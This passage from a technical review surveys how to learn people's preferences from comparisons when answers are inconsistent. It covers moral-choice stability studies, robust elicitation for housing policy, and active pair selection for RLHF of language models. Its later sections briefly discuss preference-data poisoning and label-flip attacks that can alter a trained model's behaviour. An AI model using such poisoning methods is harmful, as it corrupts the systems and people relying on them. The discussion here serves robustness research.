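The theory does not specify how large ν is for real people or which kind of error causes it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured one part of this directly in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the kidney study mentioned earlier. Online participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of fictional patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice.

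The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated patient profiles. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less. On pairs that divided the participants, they did so 10.3% of the time on average in the first study and between 12.1% and 14.2% in the second. The wider range of 10 to 18% given earlier comes from the paper's abstract. Some people gave the same answer every time, and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six pairs.

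Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the usual ones took 9.1. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either. The best predictor of stability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

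Variation of this kind can add many questions, but it is manageable. If errors are independent, finding one of 1,024 cells takes about 11 questions at an error rate of 1% and about 24 at 14%, compared with ten when there are no errors. But 14% is close to the break-even rate of about 15% for an overconfident learner that assumes 1%.

There are also signs that the preferences themselves shifted. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, the logistic models agreed 82.7% of the time on average. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model is based on 60 answers, so they also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models of these participants agreed 89.3% of the time, so limited data accounts for about 11 points of the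 disagreement. The remaining six or seven points could come from inconsistent answers to close calls, real changes of mind, or both.

Models of two different people agreed 77.7% of the time, not far below the figure for one person on two days. But this comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used data from all of their sessions and so contained less random error.

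### Active against random questions in simulation

Keswani and colleagues tested how unstable answers and a wrong model of the person affect active learning, using only simulated people. These simulated people choose between options with three to 15 features, each scored from 1 to 10. Most of them value an option by a weighted sum of its features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. The learner asks for between five and 50 comparisons and then predicts the answers to 1,000 new ones. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people.

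The study compares three ways of choosing questions. One picks pairs at random. A "version-space" method fits a linear rule to the answers so far and asks about the pair closest to the boundary between the two choices. A Bayesian method asks the question with the largest expected information gain. All three then fit the same kind of linear rule to the answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the questions.

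| Problem | Where active questions did best | Where they did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | Five features: the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change | Ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons: both methods were level with random questions or behind |
| The person follows a decision tree | Many features: the Bayesian method was marginally ahead after 30 comparisons | Few features: both were level or behind |
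| Features interact | Few interactions: both were ahead after 30 comparisons | Many interactions: about level |
| The learner can't see some features | Few missing: ahead | Many missing: the lead shrank |
| Noise in each response | The Bayesian method was ahead even with heavy noise | The version-space method lost its lead with heavy noise |
| Noise in the weights themselves | – | Both were level at almost any amount of noise |

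Active questions did clearly worse only when preferences changed, and both active methods were always ahead before the change. The simulated changes included dropping all features but one, going from one feature to all of them, and switching to entirely new weights. The worst case was a switch to new weights with ten features.

Late changes do so much harm because most answers then describe the old preferences. If the switch comes after 30 of 50 comparisons, only 20 answers describe the new preferences, which is two for each of ten weights. This hurts every method, because the final fit treats old and new answers alike. But an active learner, unlike one that asks random questions, also uses the old answers to choose its new questions. It keeps asking about pairs that would have been close calls under the old preferences, or under a mixture of old and new, and these may reveal little about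 the new ones.

The two kinds of noise had different effects, perhaps because of how Keswani and colleagues define them. Response noise adds an error of fixed typical size, σ, to the difference in value between two options, so a learner can reduce its effect by asking about pairs that differ more in value. With noise in the weights, the person's weights vary slightly from question to question. Doubling the differences between two options then doubles the error as well, so making the differences larger doesn't help.

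The same σ also means much more noise when the noise is in the weights. With ten features and random pairs, response noise with σ = 2 reverses about 8% of answers, while noise in the weights with σ = 1 reverses about 16%. Some of the difference between the two kinds is therefore due to the amount of noise.

When the model was wrong, active learning mostly lost its advantage over random questions but didn't do much worse than them. The loss was larger in the earlier simulations of choices between gambles, where adaptive questions did worse than random ones, so a designer who suspects the model is wrong can't assume that active learning will at least match random questions.

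The worst simulated case also has the least support from studies of people. Psychological research cited by Keswani and colleagues suggests that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar setting are the unstable ones. This corresponds to an early change in the simulations, from which the Bayesian method recovered well when there were five features. The shifts in the kidney study appeared between sessions on different days, so an interview in one sitting may avoid many of them. But early problems can have lasting effects, as Rulison and Loken found in adaptive ability tests.

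Keswani and colleagues suggest several fixes, such as ignoring the first few answers, giving recent answers more weight, or letting the model include interactions between features. Each fix suits a different problem, so the designer has to know which problem is present. Ignoring the first ten answers makes sense if people are still making up their minds, but it wastes a fifth of a 50-question interview if they aren't.

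### Answers without a preference behind them

These simulated people always have definite weights, even if the weights change, but real people sometimes answer questions on which they have no view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common among the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. They counted an inconsistency when one person's ratings of two nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

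In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 19.9% of 683 such cases were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 35.7% of 673 cases were inconsistent. That figure overstates the problem, because only three of the seven pairs of requests had the same meaning. In the other four, one request was more harmful than the other. On the three equivalent pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

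The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content from PRISM by likely cause. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people who had no opinion to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, judgments people formed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Four looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. The sorting relied on judgment and the sample is small, so the proportions are rough.

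For a learner, the difference between these causes matters more than the total instability. Someone with a constructed preference may weigh real considerations differently each time, so an average of their answers over several wordings is still informative. Someone with a non-attitude has no underlying weight to estimate, but a halving search will still return a cell after ten answers, and that cell will look as precise as anyone else's.

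Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent people also tend to give different answers from consistent people, collecting more of their answers won't make the errors cancel out. But part of this pattern could come from the scale. Somebody who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point gap, so they will look consistent whatever they think.

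These ratings come from fixed lists, so they don't show how well an adaptive interview would work. They do suggest an easy precaution. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of items with the wording or order changed and checking whether the answers stay the same. For the housing director, two or three repeated pairs would be enough to expose serious inconsistency, but not to measure how much there is.

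Repeating questions can't reveal a wrong model, because a director who cares about neighbourhoods may give perfectly consistent answers. To detect one, the learner has to set aside some random pairs of policies the agency might really face, and count how many of her answers its best weights mispredict. If they mispredict three out of 30, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about five points. That is too rough to choose between two good models, but precise enough for a designer to judge whether to expect the savings of a perfect fit or a poor one.

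## Choosing questions that stay useful when answers are inconsistent

The housing agency needs to pick a policy, and many weights lead to the same pick, so it doesn't need to know the director's exact weight. A learner that allows for some inconsistent answers can therefore choose the question that most improves the policy it could safely recommend, rather than the one that shrinks the range of weights fastest. Vayanos and colleagues built their method on this idea.

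### A budget for the size of errors

Their learner starts with the set of all weights it considers possible and attaches no probabilities to them. If the person prefers policy A to policy B, a hard update would delete every candidate for which A is worth less than B. Vayanos and colleagues loosen the constraint to

value of A − value of B ≥ −ε,

where ε is the size of the error in that answer, and the errors in all the answers together may not exceed a budget Γ. The corruption budget C counts wrong answers, whereas Γ measures how wrong they are. Choosing a policy that is slightly worse than the other uses up very little of it.

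To set the budget Γ, they assume that the value a person sees in each option fluctuates with standard deviation σ. For K answers and a 90% chance that the budget is large enough, their formula gives a Γ of about 1.8σ√K.

Suppose the agency is choosing among three policies. Policy A scores 8 for efficiency and 3 for equity, B scores 3 and 8, and C scores 5 on both. A director with weight w on efficiency values A at 3 + 5w, B at 8 − 5w and C at 5. Her true weight is 0.30, so B is best for her (6.5 points), followed by C (5) and A (4.5). When the learner offers her A and B, she clicks on A by mistake. A hard update would restrict w to at least 0.5. Since A and B differ in value by 10(w − 0.5) points, the loosened constraint requires only that w be at least 0.5 − Γ/10.

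The learner can now recommend a policy in two ways. It can maximise the guaranteed value, which is a policy's value under the least favourable weight still in the set. Or it can minimise the worst-case *regret*. Regret is the value a person loses because she did not get the policy that was best for her, and for a policy x its worst case is

max over w in the set of [value of the best policy at w − value of x at w].

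| Γ | Weights still possible | Best guaranteed value | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | A, 5.5 | A, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 1 | A, 5.25 | A, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 1 | A or C, 5 | A, 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1 | C, 5 | A, 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1 | C, 5 | A or C, 3 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | C, 5 | C, 3 |

With Γ = 0, the learner guarantees her 5.5 points, but she gets 4.5. Her mistake was worth 2 points, so the guarantees are sound only if Γ is at least 2. With Γ = 2, one answer is enough for a sound guarantee but not for a good recommendation as well. The regret rule still recommends A, and she loses 2 points, exactly the maximum loss it calculated.

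The table also shows the drawback of the slack. Before any question, C already guaranteed 5 points and a regret of at most 3. So once Γ reaches 1, her answer doesn't improve the guaranteed value, and once Γ reaches 3, her answer doesn't reduce the maximum regret either.

### Scoring a question by its worse answer

To choose a question, the learner finds the best recommendation after each answer to each possible pair, and scores the pair by the worse of the two results. With Γ = 1, asking about A and B reduces the worst-case regret from 3 to 1 whichever way she answers. Asking about A and C can leave the regret at 3, even though its threshold of 0.4 would make it almost as good in a halving search. If she says "A", all weights from 0.2 upwards remain possible, because A and C differ by only 5(w − 0.4) points and the same budget therefore moves the boundary twice as far as it does for A and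 B.

Scoring even a fixed list of questions this way is computationally intractable in general. The adaptive version therefore chooses each question as if it were the last, which takes under a second. Choosing ten questions for a questionnaire fixed in advance, such as one on paper, took over two hours on average.

### Other ways to allow for errors

The method grew out of the "polyhedral" methods of market research, which keep a many-sided solid of possible weights and choose questions that shrink it quickly. The original versions made hard updates, so errors propagated. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, added a probability of error to each answer. The learner then has to keep a mixture of solids, one for each set of answers it might trust, which means 1,024 solids after ten answers. With many attributes,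 a full Bayesian update often needs integrals that make choosing good questions impractical, according to *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, which seeks a compromise between the polyhedral and Bayesian approaches.

A third option is to cap the number of inconsistent answers, as *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) does. This needs integer programming because the learner has to consider which answers might be false. Vayanos and colleagues object that a cap is too conservative, since it allows absurd errors as readily as plausible ones.

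That complaint is fair for close calls, but a cap on the number of errors handles lapses of attention better than a budget for their size. If the director's weight were 0.05, clicking on A instead of B would be an error of 4.5 points. A budget large enough to cover that error makes the answer uninformative, and a smaller one excludes her true weight. A cap of one error covers the slip whatever its size, provided the learner asks enough other questions. *Robust framework for the joint learning of consumer preferences and market segmentation* (2025) treats the two problems separately, allowing for inaccurate comparisons in one part of the model and weighting past answers to handle inconsistent choices.

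Craig Boutilier and several co-authors developed the regret side of the method from the early 2000s. The learner compares its current recommendation with the alternative that could cause the most regret, and asks about the differences between them. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that the learner can stop once the worst-case regret is acceptably low, or when further questions would be too burdensome. *RIGA* (2023) uses the same stopping rule with a tolerance δ. If δ is zero, the final recommendation is the person's true favourite, but only if every answer was correct.

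Proving that a recommendation is good takes more questions than finding it. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the learner found a near-optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown number, but needed more to prove that it was near-optimal.

### Comparisons on simulated respondents

Vayanos and colleagues compared their adaptive method with random questions and four published methods, using random sets of items and 50 simulated respondents. The table gives their results after ten questions. Guaranteed value is scaled so that 0 is the guarantee before any questions and 1 is the guarantee if the learner knew the weights. Rank is the recommended item's position in the respondent's true ordering.

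| Method | Guaranteed value, worst respondent | Guaranteed value, average | True rank, worst respondent | True rank, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget | 0.91 | 0.94 | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Random questions | 0.54 | 0.70 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 0.64 | 28.4 | 6.7 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.28 | 0.66 | 27.3 | 5.7 |
| Cap on inconsistent answers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 29.9 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 0.73 | 19.4 | 4.0 |

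The first two columns favour the error-budget method because they measure guaranteed value, which it maximises and most of the other methods do not. True rank is a fairer test, and on that measure the error-budget method is clearly best for the worst-served respondent, but by the tenth question the ellipsoidal method was slightly better for the average respondent.

The regret version also did well. Its worst-case regret, averaged over interviews of one to ten questions, was 0.38, compared with 0.77 for random questions and 0.58 for the ellipsoidal method, on a scale where 1 means knowing nothing. When questions were not adapted to earlier answers, the gain was much smaller, 0.51 against 0.66.

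### Choosing a housing policy

For the homelessness application, Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 American communities, collected between 2015 and 2018. The records include each person's answers to a vulnerability survey, the help they received, and whether they were still housed a year later. The researchers used these records to generate 25 policies, each a small decision tree that assigns people to permanent supportive housing, short-term rental assistance or services only, without exceeding the number of places available.

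They estimated how each policy would have performed and described it by 17 attributes. One is effectiveness, the expected number of people still housed after a year. Two measure how easy the policy is to understand, and the other 14 concern fairness between groups defined by race, gender and age. They again simulated the people answering the questions, using 50 sets of weights, so the study tests the method on realistic policies but not on real officials.

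When respondents made no errors, seven questions were enough to recommend the best of the 25 policies to each of them. The next table shows the results after ten questions as the errors and the error budget grew.

| σ, assumed and true | Worst-case regret the learner can guarantee | Largest regret any respondent had | Worst true rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 4 |
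| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 7 |

Allowing for even modest errors more than doubles the learner's upper bound on regret, although the respondents' actual regret stayed far below it. Asking more questions doesn't always lower the bound. At σ = 0.05, it rose from 0.61 after three questions to 0.66 after seven before it fell again. The bound can rise because the error budget grows with every answer, which loosens the earlier constraints as well as the new one.

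Vayanos and colleagues also found that the adaptive recommendations barely changed when the learner assumed the wrong σ, but the mismatches they tested were small, such as assuming 0.025 when the true value was 0.02 or 0.03. When the learner assumed no errors and σ was actually 0.005, the worst recommendation after ten questions fell from first place to third.

### A test with real people

Johnston and colleagues tested the method on their online workers, choosing among 25 bed-allocation rules. Each worker answered ten questions picked by the error-budget method and ten picked at random, with three puzzles in between to clear their memory of the first set. Half did the random questions first. The researchers had already worked out the next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so neither set caused any delay.

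At the end, each worker chose between the two rules that the two sets of answers led to, without knowing which was which. Of the workers, 94 preferred the rule from the error-budget questions, 61 preferred the rule from the random questions, and 38 had no preference. This is good evidence that the error-budget questions were better than random ones, but the test didn't compare them with the four published methods. Both recommendations maximised guaranteed value, so the test also doesn't show whether that is a good way to recommend.

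### Questions that people can answer reliably

All these methods are designed to work despite errors. The learner can also prevent some errors by asking easier questions, which information gain already favours.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with real users. Fifteen people watched simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 watched a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers. However, volume removal is known to produce near-ties. In simulations, information-gain questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions.

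If the learner makes a question easier by moving its threshold, it learns less from the answer. Suppose a director's weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each pair's gain and loss add up to 10 points. Under the logistic response model with β = 1, a question with its threshold at 0.5 gets a wrong answer 14% of the time and yields 0.54 bits. A question at 0.05 gets a wrong answer 9% of the time but yields 0.17 bits, because the learner could mostly have predicted the answer. Doubling the stakes at 0.5 reduces wrong answers to 7% and increases the yield to 0.76 bits. It also halves the slack that an error budget creates. But the agency's real proposals may not include two policies that differ that much.

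Offering an "about equal" button is another way to avoid forced guesses. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a smallest noticeable difference, which they set to 1 in their simulations. In this model, when two options differ in value by 1, a person without the button picks the worse one 27% of the time. With the button, she picks the worse one 12% of the time and presses the button 38% of the time. The button consistently reduced wrong answers in the simulations.

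Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on the response model. If people find a pair hard for reasons the model leaves out, such as a confusing layout or an upsetting subject, the learner will still treat the question as easy.

### Planned repeats

Repeating a question is a poor way to gain information. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the director has just said "above 0.5". A new question at the median of the updated weights yields 0.53 bits of information, while repeating the question yields 0.21. Vayanos and colleagues exclude repeats, arguing that different questions can only improve the guarantee.

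Repeating a question adds nothing when answers are exact, but it can help when there is an error budget. Two identical answers share the budget, so each can be wrong by at most half of it. Since the budget for two answers is √2 times the budget for one, the error allowed on that question falls by about 30%. A repeat can be the better choice if the other available pairs don't affect the recommendation.

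The stronger reason to plan a few repeats is that, over many respondents, they measure how inconsistent people are. Johnston and colleagues could not check σ against their workers' true values, so they set it high to be safe. Repeated pairs would have given them an estimate. If each answer is wrong one time in ten, independently, two answers to the same pair will disagree 18% of the time. With three repeats each, 200 people would be enough to estimate a uniform error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. But three repeats use almost a third of a ten-question interview, so it makes sense to put them in a pilot survey and keep the real interview for new pairs.

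### Whether planning for the worst is too pessimistic

Most respondents are honest and reasonably careful, and worst-case planning can serve them badly. Suppose a director with a weight of 0.8 correctly chooses A over B. With Γ = 2, maximising guaranteed value allows for the possibility that her answer was a mistake, so it gives her policy C, which is worth 5 points to her, instead of A, which is worth 7.

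Vayanos and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the agency can blend its policies in any proportion, a learner that maximises guaranteed value gains nothing, in the worst case, from asking questions. An even mix of A and B is worth 5.5 points to everybody. Whatever the learner asks, one of the answers leaves a weight of 0.5 possible, and at that weight no policy is worth more than 5.5.

Regret largely avoids both problems. It recommends A to the director at 0.8, and in the blended case one exact answer about A and B cuts the worst-case regret from 2.5 points to zero. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, plans chosen by regret also led to much smaller actual losses than plans chosen by guaranteed value. A designer who is willing to put probabilities on the weights can replace worst-case regret with expected regret, as *Bayesian preference elicitation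 for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) does, but the quality of the result then depends on the quality of those probabilities.

Worst-case planning gives up a little average quality for a much better worst case. That is reasonable for a housing policy, which decides who gets a home. The agency adopts the policy once, based on one short interview, and mistakes harm people who did not answer the questions, whereas a shopper who gets a poor recommendation can return the bag. In the simulations, after ten questions, worst-case planning worsened the average true rank only slightly, from 4.0 to 4.3, and improved the rank for the worst-served respondent from 19.4 to 13.9.

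This defence works better for regret than for guaranteed value, and it holds only if Γ is large enough and the listed attributes cover what the person cares about. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating the recommended policy as a starting point for refinement. The director in the example would then compare A and B once more before the agency adopted either, and could catch her mistake.

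## Actively chosen comparisons in the training of language models

The housing agency learns one director's values from a short interview, whereas developers of language models pay many people for comparisons, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. Choosing the comparisons well could save most of that money by needing fewer of them, but each false answer would then make up a larger share of the training data.

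In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives every response a score r. They usually assume the logistic response model, with r as the value of each response. They then adjust the language model to maximise

average r − λ × KL(language model ‖ starting model).

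The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) combines the two steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A response's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model.

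A false label can shift these models a lot, but it doesn't delete anything, so later labels can correct it. Each label pushes the difference between the two scores with a force of 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. If the model is undecided, true and false labels push equally hard. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, a true label pushes with a force of 0.05 and a false one with a force of 0.95, so it takes 19 true labels on such pairs to balance one false label.

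### Which pairs to label

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that generating responses is cheap but having people judge them is expensive. A developer can therefore generate many pairs and have people label only a few. In a typical loop, described in *ActiveDPO* (2025), the current model writes pairs of responses to each prompt, a scoring rule selects a batch of pairs for people to label, and the developer retrains the model and repeats the process.

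A neural network has no list of candidates to halve, so the scoring rule needs another measure of uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and each member of the ensemble predicts how likely each response is to win in every possible pair. The learner then gets feedback on the pair for which the predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero and so is the pair's score, much as a duplicate scores zero under information gain. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

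Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses are best to compare. Zhao and Jun look for near-ties. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend a varied set of pairs with moderate differences in reward. Melikidze and colleagues get their best results from pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other.

### Measured savings

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Asghari and colleagues. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured how often its responses beat those of the same model before feedback training. Their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They say earlier studies had reported two- to fivefold reductions.

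Only part of this tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs. The new method also updated the model after every 64 comparisons and so compared its latest responses, while the ordinary method collected all its comparisons from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also tested a continually updated version with random pairs, and it too beat the ordinary method. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that requires extending the ordinary method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as they used.

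The labels were simulated. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and a random draw from the logistic formula determined the winner. Some labels therefore favoured the worse response, but only in the way that the learner's response model assumed. The same simulator also evaluated the final results.

Melikidze and colleagues compared many selection rules on the same set of about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open-weight models wrote the responses, and a large language model judged them. They used each set of labelled pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting point. Differences below 0.008 in the first column of results and 0.02 in the second could be due to chance.

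| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain of the language model (mean of four benchmarks) | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small model's, with no judging | 0.137 | 0.100 |

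The two rules that seek a wide gap each produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full unselected set. Training on the most uncertain pairs, which a halving search would favour, produced a worse language model than training on random pairs.

The method in the last row of the table required no labels. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This was the best way to train a language model with DPO, but it was much worse than random pairs for training a reward model, and it also did badly with two other training methods. The wide-gap rules worked in all of these settings. They reduce the number of labels needed, but not the computation, since all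 30 models have to answer every prompt.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. Its experiments trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each task and several automated judges, including models from the GPT-5 family. Both the active and the random learner asked about the current model's own responses. The active learner didn't win significantly more often, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

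The different baselines explain part of the conflict with Asghari and colleagues' results. Oh and colleagues updated the random learner continually as well, so they measured only the effect of choosing pairs. They also tested only one selection rule, which picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable and then the pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. That rule doesn't measure how uncertain the gap is. Wide gaps may also be more useful when the responses come from 30 different models, as in Melikidze and colleagues' work, than when they all come from one.

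Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training it on random pairs to avoid harmful responses lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges, because some training runs collapsed. With actively selected pairs, the score barely changed. The difference between random and active selection was much smaller for the two stronger models in that comparison.

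### Few tests with false labels

None of these three studies deliberately reversed labels to test whether active selection would still save as many labels. Oh and colleagues came closest by using a weak judge. Models trained on its labels often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by the same judge, but their accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10 points. Active selection did not reliably prevent this. However, a weak judge makes systematic errors, so the result doesn't show what a few scattered or malicious labels would do.

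Tests with real people are also scarce. Zhao and Jun trained reward models on human choices collected by the AI company Anthropic, and their method beat other selection rules. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which deals with simulated control tasks instead of language models, relied on synthetic labels for its main results. Labels from a crowd of real people caused difficulties, which the paper attributes to their differing preferences. It leaves learning from several annotators to future work.

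*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied wrong labels in any kind of active learning, not only in preference learning. Some methods for small labelling budgets treat each labelled example as representative of its neighbours, so one wrong label can mislead the learner about a whole group. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) adds that labelling errors are typically more common among the uncertain examples that an active learner tends to select.

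Disagreement between two people is not necessarily an error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises the common assumption that every example has one true label. If half of all people prefer a brief response and half a detailed one, the next answer will always be unpredictable, so a rule that looks for unpredictable answers will keep choosing the same pair. The ensemble of Asghari and colleagues should eventually choose other pairs, because its 100 predictions can all come to agree on a probability near 50%.

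For now, the tenfold saving applies to simulated people who make only the expected kind of mistake. Collecting fewer labels also means that a fixed number of false labels from an attacker makes up a larger share of the set. A hundred false labels are 0.05% of a set of 200,000 but 0.5% of a set of 20,000. If instead a fixed share of the labellers is unreliable, that share stays the same however many labels the developer collects.

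*SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which false data amounting to only 0.3% to 0.5% of a preference dataset was enough to change a trained model's behaviour in a harmful way. By contrast, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model by adding false comparisons to a fixed dataset may take a large number of them. The two findings are compatible because the proof covers only some attacks, and others could require less false data. Neither finding shows whether active selection makes a model easier or harder to mislead.

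### Regret when some answers are false

The strongest guarantees come from a simplified problem called the *contextual dueling bandit*. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, and shows a person two options, and the person says which is better. The learner's *regret* for the round is the total amount by which the two options fall short of the best one. If the best response is worth 1.0 and the learner shows responses worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Unlike in the housing interview, the options shown in every question count toward regret, because the person has to put up with them.

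Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of d known features. An adversary sees both options and the true answer, and may reverse up to C answers. Total regret is then at most of order

(d√T + dC) / κ,

leaving out logarithms. κ is the slope of the response curve where it is flattest, so a small κ means that some answers hardly depend on the exact difference in value. Di and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound in general, apart from constants and logarithms.

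As in the search method of Paes Leme and colleagues, false answers add to the regret instead of multiplying it. With T = 10,000 rounds and C = 50 false answers, √T + C is 150. An earlier bound for a related problem, in which the learner shows one option at a time, grows with C√T, which is 5,000.

### Discounting answers to uncertain comparisons

Di and colleagues obtain the additive bound by giving less weight to some answers. For each comparison, the learner calculates an uncertainty u, which is high when earlier comparisons reveal little about the features on which the two options differ. The answer then receives the weight

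w = min(1, α/u),

where α is a threshold that the designer sets. The learner can't tell which answers are false, so it limits the influence of any answer that it has little other evidence to check.

Weight times uncertainty u never exceeds α, so C false answers can add at most αC to the error in the estimate. Di and colleagues make α proportional to √d/C, which keeps this added error at about √d, similar to the error from random noise. The regret in each round is at most a multiple of the estimation error times u. Summed over the rounds with full weight, u is at most about √(dT). Summed over the discounted rounds, it is at most about d/α, or √d × C. Multiplying each sum by an error of √d bounds the regret at about d√T for the full-weight rounds and dC for the discounted rounds.

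The discount slows learning when everyone is honest. Suppose the options differ in only one feature, κ is 1/4, the first comparison has an uncertainty of 2, and the designer allows for ten false answers, which makes α equal to 0.2. The first answer gets a weight of 0.1. A new answer gets full weight only after about 180 answers, which together count as much as only about 100 answers at full weight. This directly reduces the benefit of active selection, because the method most heavily discounts answers to the most uncertain comparisons, which are the ones an active learner selects.

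The designer also has to choose the allowance for false answers in advance. With 20,000 comparisons, √T is about 141, so allowing for 141 false answers, or 0.7%, at most doubles the bound. Allowing for 10% makes the bound about 15 times as large, even if every answer is true. If the number of false answers exceeds the allowance, the guarantee no longer holds and regret can grow in proportion to T. This is partly unavoidable, since Di and colleagues cite a proof that no method can be nearly optimal when all answers are true and also keep regret growing more slowly than T when the number of false answers far exceeds √T.

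Di and colleagues ran simulations with five features, 32 options and 2,000 rounds. They reversed 45 answers in four different patterns, two of which used knowledge of the true preferences. Their method had lower regret than three others under all four patterns, even though they had tuned the others separately for each pattern. Its regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of false answers, as the bound predicts. The preferences were artificial, and the experiments did not involve a language model.

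### Limits of the guarantees for language models

The bound is too loose to be useful for a reward model with thousands of features. With 1,000 features and 20,000 comparisons, d√T is about 141,000, but total regret can't exceed 80,000 if regret is at most 4 per round, the cap that Di and colleagues use in their proof. The bound could be useful for a system that learns a few dozen features of people's preferences.

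The √T term and the term for false answers both contain the factor 1/κ, where κ is the slope. For the logistic curve, this factor is about 57 if values range from −2 to 2 and about 3,000 if they range from −4 to 4. Di and colleagues remove it from the √T term with a second method that estimates the slope for each pair separately. It remains in the term for false answers because an adversary can wait for pairs with an obvious winner, where the curve is flattest and a reversed answer misleads the learner most.

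Later work has extended the additive bound to more realistic conditions. Labels from a large workforce often arrive late. Youngmin Oh (2026) proves in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* that delays, too, can add to the regret instead of multiplying the damage from false answers. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that optimizes only for its worst outcomes. Optimizing for the worst tenth of outcomes multiplies the term for false answers by ten and the other main term by about three.

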